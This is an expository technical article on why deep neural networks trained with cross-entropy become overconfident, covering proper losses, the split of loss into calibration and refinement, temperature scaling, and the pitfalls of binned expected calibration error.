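# Why Deep Neural Networks Trained with Cross-Entropy Are Miscalibrated

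## Cross-entropy, calibration and what a proper loss guarantees

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a forecaster or model gives match how often the forecast events happen. Rain forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 80 of every 100 days with an 80% forecast and about 30 of every 100 days with a 30% forecast. The idea comes from meteorology. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 weather forecasts by their probability of rain. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

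A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. A deep neural network does this by computing a probability for each class through many layers of adjustable numbers (weights). Developers usually train these networks with a loss called cross-entropy, which has a theoretical guarantee: given unlimited data and no limit on the functions a network can represent, only the true class probabilities reach the lowest loss. Yet *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of its day gave their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justified. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that many later networks are well calibrated, even though they were trained with much the same loss.

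### From logits to a loss

For an input with $K$ possible classes, the last layer of a network computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiating the logits makes them positive, and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities that add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

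If a network outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network predicts class 1 with a confidence of 0.94.

Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the observed label, $-\log p_y$. In the example, the loss is 0.07 if the label is class 1, 3.07 if it is class 2, and 4.07 if it is class 3. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the observed label approaches zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training examples. Statisticians call this loss the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, and its use for scoring forecasts is much older than deep learning. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) credits the logarithmic rule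 to Good, in 1952.

### Why only the true probabilities minimize it

On any one example, this loss depends only on the probability given to the observed class, so it rewards forecasting the true class probabilities only on average over a population. Silva Filho and colleagues compare the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which incur the same loss on an example of class 1. If the true class frequencies are (0.8, 0.2, 0), one example in five belongs to class 2, and there the second forecast incurs a higher loss. Its average loss is 0.64, against 0.50 for the first.

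The general argument takes a few lines. Let $q$ be the true distribution of labels for some input and $p$ the forecast. The expected cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \log q_k}_{\text{entropy } H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the labels are, and no forecast can change it. Everything the forecaster controls sits in the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to $p$. This divergence is never negative. Since $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$, and summing over the classes that can occur,

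$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\le\; \sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

The divergence is zero only if $p_k = q_k$ for every class, so the true distribution is the only minimizer. A loss with this property is called strictly proper.

A loss is proper if the true probabilities minimize its expected value, and strictly proper if no other forecast does. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one loss, which counts mistakes, as the standard example of a loss that is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same prediction and so to the same expected number of mistakes. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, and its expected value is 0.61 for the correct forecast of 0.7, 0.63 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.9. Training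 on cross-entropy therefore rewards a network for getting its probabilities right, which training on accuracy alone, if that were practical, would not do.

So far the argument concerns a single input. A function without any restrictions can choose its forecast for each input separately, so the function with the lowest expected loss over all inputs is $f^*(x) = P(Y \mid X = x)$, the true conditional distribution of the label $Y$ given the input. (On inputs that never occur, it can do anything.)

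### Calibration and refinement

No real network reaches $f^*$, and it helps to know how it falls short. Let $f(X)$ be the vector of probabilities that a classifier outputs, and let $Y$ be the label written as a vector with a 1 for the observed class and 0 elsewhere. Among all inputs that receive the same output vector, the classes occur with frequencies $C = E[Y \mid f(X)]$. A classifier is fully calibrated if $f(X) = C$ for almost every input. For example, when it outputs (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the three classes occur 70%, 10% and 20% of the time.

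The optimal classifier $f^*$ meets this condition, but so do many others. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove that a classifier is calibrated if it outputs the class frequencies given any feature of the input. If that feature is a constant, the classifier outputs the overall class frequencies for every input, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless because it ignores the input.

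Cross-entropy accounts for both virtues. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the split for any strictly proper loss and any finite number of classes. Fix an output vector. The labels behind it follow the distribution $C$, so the expected loss there is $H(C) + \mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(X))$, by the same algebra as before. Averaging over all output vectors gives

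$$E[-\log f_Y(X)] \;=\; \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(X))\big]}_{\text{calibration term}} \;+\; \underbrace{E\big[H(C)\big]}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

where $f_Y(X)$ is the probability given to the observed label. The calibration term is the price of outputs that differ from the frequencies behind them. The refinement term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the output is known, and it is low when the classifier separates the classes well. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, add a useful reading: the calibration term is exactly the amount by which the best possible relabelling of the outputs would lower the loss, and the refinement term is what would be left.

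Silva Filho and colleagues work through a case with ten examples. Four of them receive the output (0.9, 0.1, 0), and their labels are class 1 three times and class 2 once, so $C$ is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The other six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and their labels are class 1 once, class 2 three times and class 3 twice, so $C$ is about (0.17, 0.50, 0.33). The average cross-entropy is 1.12, of which 0.29 is calibration loss and 0.83 is refinement loss. Replacing each output with its $C$ would remove the calibration loss and leave 0.83. The optimal classifier has a lower loss on these examples, 0.64, because the group of six mixes two kinds of input with different true probabilities, and the original classifier gives both the same output.

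Training lowers the sum of the two terms, but one term can rise if the other falls by more. Consider a classifier for two equally common classes that always has a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. Its loss is 0.61, all from the refinement term. After more training, it is right 85% of the time, but its confidence has risen to 0.95. The refinement term has dropped to 0.42 and the calibration term has risen from zero to 0.07, for a total loss of 0.49. The loss has improved even though the classifier has gone from calibrated to overconfident.

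Berta and colleagues observed this kind of divergence when they trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. As it trained, they estimated both terms on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training). The terms reached their minimums at different times, and neither was at its minimum when the validation loss was lowest. In the typical case they describe, the network learns to separate the training examples well and then has to become very confident to stay calibrated on them. It is less accurate on new data, so the same confidence is too high there, even though its ability to tell classes apart may still be improving.

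In a simple model studied by Berta and colleagues, the two terms are exactly independent. The inputs of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and opposite means, and a classifier with weight vector $w$ outputs $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The refinement term depends only on the expertise level, which measures how well the direction of $w$ matches the best direction. The length of $w$, scaled by the spread of the data, sets the confidence level. The calibration term is zero when the two levels are equal. Doubling $w$ leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the probabilities more extreme, and the model does not constrain the length of $w$ to match the expertise level.

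*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports the reverse trade-off, in which existing calibration methods can improve calibration metrics while making refinement worse. As with the constant classifier, a low calibration error alone is therefore not evidence of good probabilities.

### Calibration of the predicted class

Full calibration is hard to check when there are many classes, because few inputs share even roughly the same output vector. Most work on deep networks uses a weaker condition, which looks only at the predicted class $\hat{Y}$ and its confidence $\hat{P}$:

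$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

"Calibration" without a qualifier usually means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. A network is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy at that confidence, and underconfident where it is lower.

The weaker condition does not constrain how often each of the classes other than the predicted one occurs. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, give the example of an output of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Under full calibration, inputs with this output belong to the three classes 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The weaker condition guarantees only that predictions with a confidence of 40% are right 40% of the time. In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a car gives "no creature" a probability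 of 0.9, and it may matter a lot whether the other 0.1 belongs to "person" or to "animal".

Even the confidence can be wrong for particular kinds of output. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a classifier with six equally frequent outputs, each with a confidence of 0.6. The predicted class is right 60% of the time for two of these outputs, 70% for two others and 50% for the last two. The average is 60%, so the classifier passes a test that compares confidence with average accuracy. It also passes a stricter test that checks the probability of each class separately. Yet none of the six outputs matches the true frequencies of all the classes.

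Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, since accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Some diagrams place each point at the centre of its bin rather than at the average confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can move a point by up to half the bin's width and make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. The diagram alone also does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

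Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts those counts back in and reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is the average confidence. Here is an invented set of 100 predictions from a ten-class network, in three bins of equal width:

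| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.085. Most of it comes from the top bin, which holds most of the predictions and where the network is overconfident. In the bottom bin, the network is underconfident. ECE counts gaps in both directions as errors, so it does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Here, the average confidence (0.735) is higher than the accuracy (0.67), which shows that the network is overconfident overall. The difference between these averages is only 0.065, smaller than the ECE, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

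ECE and the calibration term of cross-entropy both measure how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. ECE uses the absolute difference for the predicted class only, while the calibration term uses the KL divergence over the whole probability vector, so the two can rank classifiers differently. ECE estimates from finite samples are also biased and depend on the choice of bins.

### Temperature scaling

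If the trouble is that probabilities are too extreme across the board, one can try to soften them all at once. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought to the calibration of neural networks, divides every logit by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal, and in the limit every class gets $1/K$. Temperatures below 1 raise the confidence towards 1. After training, one keeps the network's weights fixed and chooses the $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out data.

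With the logits (4, 1, 0), a temperature of 2 gives (2, 0.5, 0). The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, their sum is 10.04, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The confidence has dropped from 0.94 to 0.74, and the prediction is still class 1. Dividing by a positive number always keeps the logits in the same order, so temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. It also leaves the refinement term unchanged, because the old probabilities can be recovered from the new ones, so the output carries as much information about the label as before. Any reduction in loss therefore comes from better calibration.

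The example also shows how to choose a temperature using held-out data. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the loss on a correct prediction from 0.07 to 0.31, but reduces the loss from 3.07 to 1.81 when the label is class 2. Suppose that many held-out inputs have these same logits and that the label is class 2 whenever the prediction is wrong. Temperature 2 then gives a lower average loss than temperature 1 if the prediction is right less than about 84% of the time, and a higher average loss if it is right more often.

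### Where the guarantee can fail

Strict propriety guarantees that, under a given distribution, the true conditional probability has lower expected cross-entropy than any other function from inputs to probabilities. Real training departs from this ideal in four ways.

Training lowers the average loss over a finite set of examples, and in most datasets each input appears once, with one label. If an input belongs to class A with a probability of 0.7 and its one label is A, the forecast with the lowest loss on that example is 1.0. A network flexible enough to fit every example separately can move towards such forecasts on all of them, and since the softmax of finite logits never quite reaches 1, it can always lower the training loss further by enlarging the logits. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that networks trained with Muon, an algorithm for updating weights, reached unusually large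 margins on the training data (the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit). These networks were well calibrated on the training data, with an ECE close to zero, but severely overconfident on test data.

More data would not help if the model class, the set of functions that the model can represent, is too narrow. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression on a single number $x$. Half of the examples belong to class 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half to class 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest expected cross-entropy, which is the best that unlimited data and perfect optimization could produce, reaches about 0.81 at $x = 1$, although the true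 probability just to the left of that point is 0.5. The model class does contain a perfectly calibrated function, the flat line at 0.5, but it has a higher loss because it ignores what $x$ reveals about the class. When the model class does not contain the true probability function, minimizing a strictly proper loss may improve refinement but worsen calibration.

Optimization rarely reaches the minimum of the loss. Training uses stochastic gradient descent or one of its variants, which change the weights in small steps computed from small batches of examples. Błasiok and colleagues note that one can expect such methods to find only approximate local minima. Developers also often stop training when the validation loss is lowest, and Berta and colleagues found that some calibration error remains at that point. The error can also be underconfidence, since a network stopped while its logits are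 still small can give probabilities too close to equal.

Finally, the distribution can change between training and use. The expected loss puts no constraint on inputs that never occur in training, so the guarantee does not cover new kinds of input. Calibration can also fail when familiar inputs occur in new proportions. In the ten-example case above, six examples shared one output, and the corrected output for them was (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). Two of the six were of a kind whose true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and four were of a kind with (0, 0.5, 0.5). If four are instead of the first kind and two of the second, the class frequencies become (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), and the corrected output is wrong for classes 1 and 3, although the true probabilities for each kind of input have not changed. The optimal classifier would remain calibrated after this change because it gives each kind its own probabilities.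 Calibration on the old data does not guarantee this, and neither does a temperature fitted on that data. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution.

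## How calibration error is estimated and how the estimate misleads

The ECE of a test set is an estimate. What it tries to measure is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the whole population, at each exact value of the confidence $\hat{P}$:

$$E\Big[\,\big|P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}\,\big|\,\Big]$$

A network rarely outputs the same confidence twice, and a single prediction is either right or wrong, so a test set does not show the accuracy at any one confidence. Binning instead measures accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidences. This pooling can hide real error, and random variation within small bins can create apparent error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate has to account for both effects.

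### Errors that cancel within a bin

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) constructs a classifier that makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 predictions fall between 0.5 and 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With 20 bins, a boundary at 0.55 separates the two groups and the ECE rises to 0.465.

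Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error and may lower it. For any set of bins, they can construct a distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a real network, VGG16, which they had recalibrated on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. They conclude that the coarse bins had hidden the difference. However, finer bins also hold fewer predictions, which by itself raises the measured error unless the estimate corrects for it.

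### Noise that looks like error

Suppose a perfectly calibrated network has a confidence of 0.7 on each of 10,000 test examples, and we sort its predictions into 1,000 bins of ten. (Identical confidences would normally share a bin, but confidences between 0.699 and 0.701 would give almost the same result.) On average, seven predictions in a bin are right, but exactly seven are right in only 27% of bins. In another 43%, six or eight are right, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1. In the remaining 30%, the gap is at least 0.2. The average gap, and therefore the estimated ECE, is about 0.11, even though the network's true calibration error is zero. With 15 bins of about 667 predictions, the estimate falls to about 0.014.

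For a calibrated bin with accuracy $a$ and $m$ predictions, the expected gap is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}} \;\approx\; 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

so halving the noise takes four times as many predictions per bin.

This bias is largest when the true calibration error is small. Chance might move a bin's measured accuracy by 0.02 in either direction. If the true gap is 0.2, these movements average out, but if it is zero, each one adds to the ECE. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) confirmed this by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the outputs of real networks, generated artificial test sets from those curves, and compared the binned estimate with the true error, which they could calculate. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. For other models the estimate could be too high or too low,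 and the number of bins that minimized the bias grew with the size of the test set.

Temperature scaling removes much of the real error, so noise should make up a larger share of what remains. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report results consistent with this in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, which measured the ECE of 117,702 small convolutional networks using 5 to 500 bins. ECE generally rose with the number of bins, but it rose more after temperature scaling, doubling at 100 bins and reaching five times its original value at 500. The ranking of the rescaled networks by ECE with 500 bins was almost uncorrelated with their ranking with 100.

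### How the number of bins can reverse a finding

The noise also depends on accuracy. The product $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7 and 0.05 at 0.95. With 400 predictions in a bin, a calibrated model therefore shows an average gap of about 0.018 if its accuracy is 0.7, and about 0.009 if it is 0.95.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, identify a further effect. Let $A$ be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. If we estimate the squared gap in a bin from $m$ predictions, noise adds on average

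$$\frac{1}{m}\big(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A, C]\big)$$

The first variance is $a(1-a)$, which shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The covariance is larger when correct predictions have higher confidence than wrong ones within the same bin. This happens more often with accurate models and further reduces their noise.

The difference is large enough to change a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of image classifiers based on the ResNet design, that differed in size and in the amount and length of their pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE on ImageNet varied almost linearly with the share of wrong predictions, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. Extra bins add more noise to the ECE estimates of less accurate models, which tends to make the more accurate models look better calibrated. Using fewer bins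 has the opposite effect.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Researchers usually compute ECE with 10 to 20 bins of equal width. Most networks are very confident on most inputs, so one or two bins near a confidence of 1 tend to dominate the ECE, while others are nearly empty. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are common and wide where predictions are rare.

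Equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues. They also gave more stable rankings when Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods for one network on CIFAR-10 using between 10 and 50 bins. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins. However, equal-mass bins are wide where predictions are sparse, and errors can cancel more easily in a wide bin.

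Roelofs and colleagues also propose an estimator, ECE-sweep, that sets the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. It assumes that true accuracy rises with confidence, and treats any dip as noise. For each of ten networks, the researchers tested whether the estimators identified the best of three recalibration methods, using curves fitted to the data to determine which was best. ECE-sweep identified the best method for seven networks, and the standard ECE did for three.

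### Measuring each class separately

Ordinary ECE pools all classes, so overconfidence on cats can offset underconfidence on dogs. It also ignores every probability except the largest. Class-wise ECE, which Nixon and colleagues call static calibration error, bins the probabilities of each class $k$ separately, compares them with how often that class occurs, and averages over the $K$ classes:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_{bk}}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b,k)-\mathrm{conf}(b,k)\big|$$

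Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ for class $k$, and $\mathrm{acc}(b,k)$ is the share of them for which $k$ is the true class. A value of zero still does not imply full calibration; the six-output classifier of Vaicenavicius and colleagues is a counterexample.

The choice between the two measures can change which method looks best. When Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods on the same CIFAR-10 predictions, temperature scaling came first by ECE and fourth by class-wise ECE. In their ImageNet test, histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the average accuracy of its bin, lowered ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. The error for the predicted class, computed separately for each class, fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Some of the remaining 0.181 must be noise, since the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class.

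With many classes, most of the probabilities are close to zero, and these dominate the class-wise average. Tao and colleagues found that class-wise ECE with equal-mass bins correlated negatively with other common measures on a 120-class version of ImageNet, and they doubt that it is reliable. Most of the other measures they tested, including ordinary ECE, ranked the networks similarly.

### Subtracting the noise

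The size of the noise is predictable, so one can estimate it and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues study a correction from meteorology for the squared calibration error. In a bin with $m$ predictions, average confidence $s$ and observed accuracy $\hat{a}$, it replaces the squared gap with

$$(s-\hat{a})^2 - \frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{m-1}$$

In the earlier example with ten predictions at a confidence of 0.7, a bin with nine right contributes 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, and a bin with seven right contributes 0 − 0.023 = −0.023. For a calibrated network, the positive and negative contributions cancel exactly on average. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples the corrected estimate needs for a given relative precision grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the uncorrected estimate needs grows in proportion to the number of bins.

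They found no such formula for ECE, which uses absolute gaps, so they simulate the noise with random draws and subtract its average. This worked well in their experiments, but they call it a heuristic and leave open whether it has a guarantee. Neither correction recovers errors that cancel within a bin. Both also need enough predictions in every bin (the formula divides by zero if a bin has only one), so *h-calibration* (2025) does not apply the correction to equal-width bins.

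Roelofs and colleagues found that the corrected estimator works better for perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep works better for miscalibrated ones. But users have to choose between them before they know whether their model is miscalibrated.

### Estimators without bins

No estimator can solve the problem completely. Unless we make assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, accuracy could jump between neighbouring confidence values, as in the classifier with confidences of 0.52 and 0.58, and a finite sample could miss the jump. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that, without such assumptions, no estimator of the squared version of ECE is guaranteed to be accurate at any given sample size.

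Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, settle for an estimate that errs in a known direction. They point out that the binned ECE amounts to fitting a step function to the test labels and then measuring its distance from the confidences on those same labels, which invites overfitting. Their method fits a recalibration function $g$ on one part of the test data and evaluates it on the rest. With two classes, or for the predicted class only, the estimate is the average over the remaining examples of

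$$\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\hat{p}_i)-\hat{p}_i\big)\,\big(c_i-\hat{p}_i\big)$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence and $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is not. Only the direction in which $g$ moves a confidence matters. If it moves every confidence in the right direction, the expected value is the true calibration error, and any wrong direction lowers it. The estimate is therefore never too high on average. For the calibrated network with confidences of 0.7, its expected value is zero, compared with 0.11 or 0.014 for the binned ECE.

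The drawback is that the method misses real error when $g$ is poorly fitted. In its developers' own benchmark of partly synthetic tasks, it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two classes and the most accurate of five for more than two. It can also divide the error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

Another approach is to estimate a different quantity, the smooth calibration error. It is the largest value of $E[w(\hat{P})(c-\hat{P})]$ over all functions $w$ that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. For this expectation to equal the full error of 0.465 in the classifier of Nixon and colleagues, $w$ would have to rise from −1 at 0.52 to 1 at 0.58. The slope limit allows a rise of only 0.06, so the smooth error is about 0.017. A low value makes sense because moving every confidence by 0.03, to 0.55, would calibrate the classifier. Błasiok and colleagues use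 this measure in their theorem on when minimizing a proper loss yields calibration.

Other estimators replace bins with a kernel, which gives nearby predictions more weight than distant ones. They can handle the whole probability vector, where binning fails. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that one such estimator converges with unlimited data, but that the best kernel for a finite test set is unclear.

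### The Brier score and log-likelihood

Another option is to report a proper loss on the test set, such as the NLL or the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the observed labels. Both are averages over examples rather than bins, so they have no binning bias. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, suggest the Brier score as an alternative to ECE for this reason.

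Neither score measures calibration alone, since both also reward accuracy. In the earlier example, where a classifier became more accurate but overconfident, the Brier score improves just as the cross-entropy did. Minderer and colleagues try to remove the influence of accuracy by fitting a line that predicts each model's score from its classification error, then comparing how far the models lie above or below it. This helps with a large collection of models, but the result depends on which models are included.

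### Comparing two published ECE values

Calibration errors are comparable only if they come from the same formula. Formulas differ in the number of bins, in whether the bins have equal width or equal mass, and in whether the error covers only the predicted class. Class-wise ECE with $K$ classes cannot exceed $2/K$, so with 1,000 classes it is at most 0.002, however poor the classifier. Some papers also report the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which is never smaller than the average gap. The name of a measure may not be enough to identify its formula. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that a widely used implementation of static calibration error computes something different from the published definition.

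How much of a measured ECE could be noise depends on the size of the test set and the number of bins. A perfectly calibrated network with $n$ predictions in $M$ bins has an expected ECE of at most about $0.4\sqrt{M/n}$, wherever the bin boundaries are. This bound is 0.015 for 10,000 predictions in 15 bins and 0.1 for 8,000 predictions in 500 bins. An ECE of 0.067 with 15 bins and 10,000 predictions would therefore reflect real miscalibration, while a difference between 0.010 and 0.013 might be noise. Resampling the test set gives an interval for the random variation in the estimate but does not reveal its bias.

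Comparing two networks' ECE values also requires checking whether the networks differ in accuracy, since the estimate for the less accurate one is usually noisier, and whether both values were measured at the same stage, before or after temperature scaling. If the predictions are available, the most useful check is to recompute both values with several bin counts. If the ranking changes, the ECE values do not show which network is better calibrated.

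## Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that this no longer held. Their first example compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

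They then measured many more networks, using ECE with 15 equal-width bins and giving it as a percentage (5% is the same as 0.05). These are the values before any correction on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of training images:

| Network | Layers | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5 | 3.02% | 4.85% |
| DenseNet | 40 | 3.28% | 10.37% |
| ResNet with stochastic depth | 110 | 4.12% | 12.67% |
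| Wide ResNet | 32 | 4.52% | 15.00% |
| ResNet | 110 | 4.60% | 16.53% |

(Stochastic depth means skipping random layers during training.) On ImageNet, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 5.48% and a 161-layer DenseNet had 6.28%. Non-convolutional networks trained on text were also miscalibrated. A three-layer network that classified news articles had an ECE of 8.02%, and a recurrent network that rated the sentiment of film reviews had about 6.7%.

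The five networks rank in the same order by ECE on both datasets, but the dataset matters at least as much as the network. The 110-layer ResNet's ECE is 3.6 times higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The number of layers alone also predicts little about ECE. The 32-layer Wide ResNet had a higher ECE than the 40-layer DenseNet, and a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of only 0.44% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

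Part of the explanation is that accuracy limits how overconfident a network can be. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so if a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is at most its error rate. The SVHN network misclassified 1.98% of the test images, and a network that classified Reuters news articles had an error rate of 2.97% and an ECE of 0.85%. Guo and colleagues consider the ratio of ECE to error on these two datasets comparable to the ratio on the others. The Reuters ECE may also be mostly noise, since a perfectly calibrated network with the same accuracy could have an expected ECE of up to about 1% on the 2,189 test articles.

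LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet differ in many ways at once, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. Guo and colleagues therefore varied four factors separately:

| Factor | Network | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (number of layers) | ResNet on CIFAR-100 | 64 filters per layer | ECE rose substantially with depth |
| Width (filters per layer) | ResNet on CIFAR-100 | 14 layers | ECE rose substantially with width |
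| Batch normalization | Six-layer convolutional network | Number of layers | ECE was higher with it, accuracy slightly better |
| Weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | Data augmentation and batch normalization | ECE fell as weight decay increased |

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that high capacity and weak regularization are closely related to miscalibration, but says it "cannot claim causality". (Capacity is the range of functions a network can fit, and regularization is anything that discourages it from fitting the training data too closely.) Changing depth, width, batch normalization or weight decay also affects how well the network fits the training data and how accurate it is on new data, and the experiments did not hold either of these constant. The paper's conclusion is less cautious and describes "strong effects" on calibration.

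### Depth and width

Guo and colleagues argue that a larger network ends up more confident on average because it can more easily classify almost every training example correctly and then lower the training loss further by enlarging its logits. If this is right, depth and width cause overconfidence only because they make the training set easier to fit. Wang's (2023) survey, *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives much the same account and adds that scarce data makes the problem worse.

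Calibration can also worsen with depth within a single network. Some networks have extra classifiers attached to intermediate layers so that they can stop early on easy inputs. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) measured the calibration of all eight classifiers in one such network, a large MSDNet, on CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose from 65.1% at the first classifier to 74.9% at the last, while ECE rose from 6.2% to 13.9%, with one small dip. A smaller version of the network was less overconfident, particularly at the later classifiers. The eight classifiers shared the same training data, so differences in data cannot explain the rise in ECE. But the later classifiers probably also fit the training set better, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the added depth or the closer fit caused the rise.

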